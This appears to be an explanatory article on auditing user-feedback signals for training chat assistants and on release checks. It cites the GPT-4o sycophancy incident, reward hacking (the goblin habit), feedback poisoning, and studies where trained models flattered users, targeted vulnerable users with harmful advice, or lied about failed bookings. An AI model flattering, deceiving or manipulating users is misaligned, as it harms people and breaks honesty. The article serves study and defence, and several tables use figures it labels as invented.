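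Users' later judgements provide a check that doesn't rely on the experts' values, but they miss any error that users haven't discovered. Users and experts can also share a bias, such as a preference for confident writing, and comparing their judgements won't reveal it.

The company can also report the gap under rival targets. The figures here are invented.

| Target value | Who judges | Gap, agreeable minus frank |
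|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | Users, at once | +0.12 |
| Satisfaction on later reflection | Users, a week later | −0.04 |
| Task success | Specialists | −0.10 |

The table shows that the case for frank replies depends on caring about more than the first reaction. It doesn't settle which target is right or who should decide for users who disagree with each other, but a company that publishes only the last row has made that decision without saying so.

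### Whether to correct a signal, search with it or drop it

The auditor then tests the correction on the judged replies that were held back. For each kind of reply that training might favour, the auditor compares the corrected scores with the verdicts on those replies, then decides how to use the signal.

| Result on fresh judged replies | Use of the signal |
|---|---|
| The corrected signal ranks the kinds of reply as the judges do, under every target the company has adopted, and is more accurate than the judged replies alone | Correct it and train on it |
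| It fails that test, but some events mark replies that are bad much more often than average | Use it only to find problems |
| Good and bad replies of the same kind produce the event about equally often | Drop it |

For the last row, the auditor should look at the ratio of the two rates. If 0.5% of good replies and 0.1% of bad ones get a heart, the signal may be worth correcting, provided the company can estimate the rates well enough. If both rates are 0.3%, more data won't help, because good and bad replies are equally likely to get a heart.

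Clicks that are unfit for training can still help engineers find bad replies. In the invented budget, even after reweighting, agreeable replies score 0.10 higher than frank ones on clicks, although the judges prefer the frank ones, so the clicks fail the test for training. But if judges find that 70% of replies with a thumbs-down are bad, against about 35% of all logged replies, engineers will find about twice as many bad replies per hour by reading those with a thumbs-down as by reading at random. They should still read some random replies, because a flattering answer that endorses a bad plan seldom gets a thumbs-down.

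## Test the trained model with evidence from outside the log

An audit tests the signal on replies that the old assistant wrote. Training then produces an assistant that writes different replies, with more of the kinds that scored highest. Some of those kinds scored highly because they were good and others because of errors in the signal, so training on a signal that looked accurate in the audit can still make the assistant worse.

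### How training selects for error

Suppose reply quality and the signal's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error averages zero, so an auditor who checks random replies finds no bias. But if training picks the highest-scoring of four replies, the winner scores 1.46 points above average, of which only 0.73 points come from better quality and the rest is error. With 16 candidates, the error in the winner's score grows to 1.25 points.

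An auditor could easily overlook a kind of reply that is rare before training but common afterwards. In the earlier flattery example, training raised the share of replies with a high-scoring phrase from 0.5% to 48%. A reference sample of 2,000 replies drawn before training would contain about ten with that phrase.

### How the model changes the next log

The new assistant also writes the replies in the next log. In the example of frank and agreeable replies, three rounds of training raised the share of agreeable replies from 5% to 97%. A log of 100,000 replies would then contain only 3,000 frank ones. At the earlier click rate of 2.6%, 78 of these would get a click, so their thumbs-up share would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. If half the replies were frank, the margin would be about 3 points. The company can avoid this shortage of frank replies by having an older version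 answer a small random share of conversations.

Reward models also become less accurate as the product changes. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to late September 2024. It predicted 72.5% of the choices in its newest batch of data, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. In a harder set, where annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Training on the new batches raised accuracy again. The batches may also have differed in other ways, so the new versions of the assistant may not explain the whole drop.

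OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a feedback loop in more detail. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same task. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest.

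The habit spread to replies written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then found many goblins and gremlins in the example replies it had used to train GPT-5.5. It had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. This reward didn't come from users' clicks, but a habit learned from clicks could spread in the same way. A habit such as unwarranted agreement might also be harder to find, because nobody can search for it as easily as for the word "goblin".

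Users can exploit such a loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback, of a kind any user can give, was enough to make a retrained model spread false information in its replies.

### Why an A/B test can repeat the error

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. This makes the two groups comparable, so any difference in clicks beyond chance comes from the versions. But that difference still has two parts:

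$$\Delta_{\text{clicks}}=\Delta_v+\Delta_e$$

Here $\Delta_v$ is the change in the target value and $\Delta_e$ is the change in the error. Neither random assignment nor a larger test separates them.

In the frank and agreeable example with $\beta=0.1$, training raises the share of agreeable replies from 50% to 89%. An A/B test would show the thumbs-up share of clicks rising from 66% to 73%, even though the true share of good replies falls from 65% to 61%. The company would correctly conclude that the new version earns more approval, and would release it despite the drop in quality.

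A second measure helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. In the earlier experiments, flattery raised both ratings and people's stated likelihood of returning, so clicks and return visits could agree and both be misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

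OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Other accounts differ on the cause. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (a standing instruction that the model receives with every conversation) that had unintended effects. OpenAI would have to compare versions trained with and without the clicks to find out how much they contributed,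 and its account reports no such comparison.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test. It judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

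Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system message to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The most vocal users complained immediately, but their complaints don't show that most users disliked the update, so the A/B test may have measured average approval correctly.

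The March version that OpenAI restored was also a flawed baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, which included that version, as too sycophantic.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to:

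- treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early
- announce even subtle changes, along with known limitations.

Neither statement gives the weight of the clicks before or after the incident.

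PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives the figures OpenAI later reported for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Georgetown Law (2025) describes a five-step process that OpenAI announced for harmful replies to people with mental health problems: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach, reduce the risk and keep measuring.

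The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Version 12 of Meta's chat characters

Meta's version 12 failed differently, because the live test contradicted the reward model. It had a win rate of 70.7% on the reward model for user traffic but only 43.7% on the one for internal traffic. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth rose by just 0.05%.

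Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the assistant towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

The limit is sensible, but it is based on only one failure and a handful of successes. It also applies to each release separately, so gains can add up across releases. If eight versions in a row each beat their predecessor 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the last would beat the original 96% of the time. Retraining the reward model between releases reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

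Tracking the models' style would not have identified the failure as clearly. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 was one of the most successful, with an 18.2% gain in engagement depth.

The live test could reveal the problem with version 12 because it measured actual use, while the main reward was based on annotators' preferences. Use was also the company's goal, since Nie and colleagues define success as higher engagement. If version 12 had increased use by making people dependent on it, the increase would still have counted as an improvement.

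### Predicting the result of a live test

Live tests take time and traffic, so companies try to predict their results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions at Meta. They trained a classifier on logs to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. They then had candidate versions of an assistant answer 4,832 fixed prompts, scored the replies and compared the scores with the results of A/B tests.

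The classifier's raw scores achieved an F1 score of 75.8% on 286 comparisons, some of which the team had used in development. F1 combines the share of confident predictions that were right with the share of real effects that the predictions found. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, F1 fell to 34.3%, and the raw scores predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

The team had also used earlier experiments to learn a correction that turns offline scores into predicted changes in engagement. With this correction, F1 on the later experiments was 81.1%, and no predictions were in the wrong direction. The result is more convincing because the researchers had fixed the correction before those experiments ran, though they hadn't fixed their analysis plan.

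So a classifier can predict the old log well and still evaluate new versions wrongly. The correction fixes this only for engagement, the outcome it was trained to predict. An auditor could use the same design with judges' verdicts as the outcome, but would need verdicts on many past versions.

### Harm that averages hide

A version of an assistant can improve the average conversation and still harm a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval.

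Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

Suppose such a model gives harmful replies to 80% of gameable users and to nobody else. The overall rate is then 1.6%. A random sample of 2,000 users would include about 40 gameable ones, and an auditor who didn't separate them might dismiss the 32 or so harmful replies as occasional mistakes.

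Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Another approach used a second model to remove problematic conversations from training. In a booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying to users that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

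No real users took part, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in a product.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the work to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, so the study didn't retest the 2% result. It measured how much more harmful the replies were to gameable users than to other users.

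| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and this gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the first setting and more harmful in the other two. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the gap well for advice on trying something harmful.

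Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models were better protected against learning to write harmful replies when they trained only on their own replies. A model that rarely writes harmful replies then has few of them to reinforce. Training on other models' replies can bypass this protection, which is a risk for companies that reuse old logs.

Averages also hide differences between topics in real use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

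### Checks before and after release

The release procedure needs at least one measure that the company has never used for training. The obvious choice is judges' verdicts on random replies, which must come from the new version. The measure becomes less independent if the company uses it to choose between many candidates. If 20 candidates are equally good and judges assess 2,000 replies from each, the highest-scoring candidate will on average score about 2 percentage points too high by chance. The judges should therefore assess the winner again on fresh replies.

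The auditor should sample small user groups separately and report their results alongside the average. Companies often don't know which users are vulnerable, but they can write pairs of test prompts that make the same request and differ only in the cues about the user. One prompt might come from someone seeking approval to stop taking a medicine, and the other from someone cautiously considering it. If the assistant is more encouraging in the first case, the auditor has found the pattern that Williams and colleagues describe.

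The company should also name the behaviours it will track before it sees any results. These could include agreement with false claims, unnecessary goodbyes and broken tool calls. If it tests 20 behaviours that haven't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A threshold of 0.25% for each behaviour reduces this to about 5%. Nobody would have thought to list a habit of mentioning goblins, so testers should also read replies from both versions without knowing which is which, and use a script to find words that have become more common.

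Testing for some behaviours requires an experiment with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. A model could score badly on one of these measures and well on the other.

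To find out what the log contributes, the company can train several versions of the model with different weights on the log-based reward, including zero. If raising the weight increases clicks but lowers judged quality, the weight is too high. When an update combines several changes, the company should test them together as well as separately. These invented figures show the share of sycophantic replies to a fixed set of prompts.

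| | Without other changes | With other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without thumbs reward | 5% | 6% |
| With thumbs reward | 7% | 15% |

The thumbs reward adds 2 points on its own, and the other changes add 1 without it. Together they add 10. Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions of the model, which is expensive. Small models would be cheaper, but Eshuijs and colleagues' results suggest that findings from small models may not hold for large ones.

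After release, a randomly chosen group of users should keep the old version for several months. The company can then compare satisfaction, regret and welfare between the groups, including people who have stopped using the product. The warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' experiment became less appealing over time, which suggests that a week is too short.

Detecting rare harms requires many users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A test would need about 34,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

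### Stopping rules

The company should decide in advance which results would stop a release, because good engagement figures make it tempting to explain away bad results. The thresholds here are invented.

| Evidence | Stop or withdraw the version if |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts on fresh replies | The results can't rule out a fall in quality of 5 percentage points |
| Paired prompts | Harmful replies are clearly more common when the user seems vulnerable |
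| Named behaviours | Any of them exceeds its agreed limit |
| Reward models | One win rate is above 65%, or the two models prefer different versions |
| Testers | Several independently report the same problem, and further tests don't rule it out |
| Users after release | Later satisfaction or welfare is clearly lower than in the group with the old version |

If the first rule in the table stopped a release only for a statistically significant decline, a company could pass almost any version by judging very few replies. Under the rule as written, with 2,000 judged replies from each version, a new version of equal quality would pass about 91% of the time, and the assistant in the A/B example, which is 4 points worse than its predecessor, would pass about 11% of the time.

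Repeated checks after release also need stricter thresholds. Checking the results ten times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. A company may accept more false alarms when checking for serious harms, since withdrawing a good version for a week usually does less damage than leaving a dangerous one in use.

The company should also compare each new version with a fixed older version, not just the one it replaces. Five releases that each lower quality by 2 points could all pass the first rule, but together they would lower it by 10. The company can also return to the fixed version if its recent releases share a fault.
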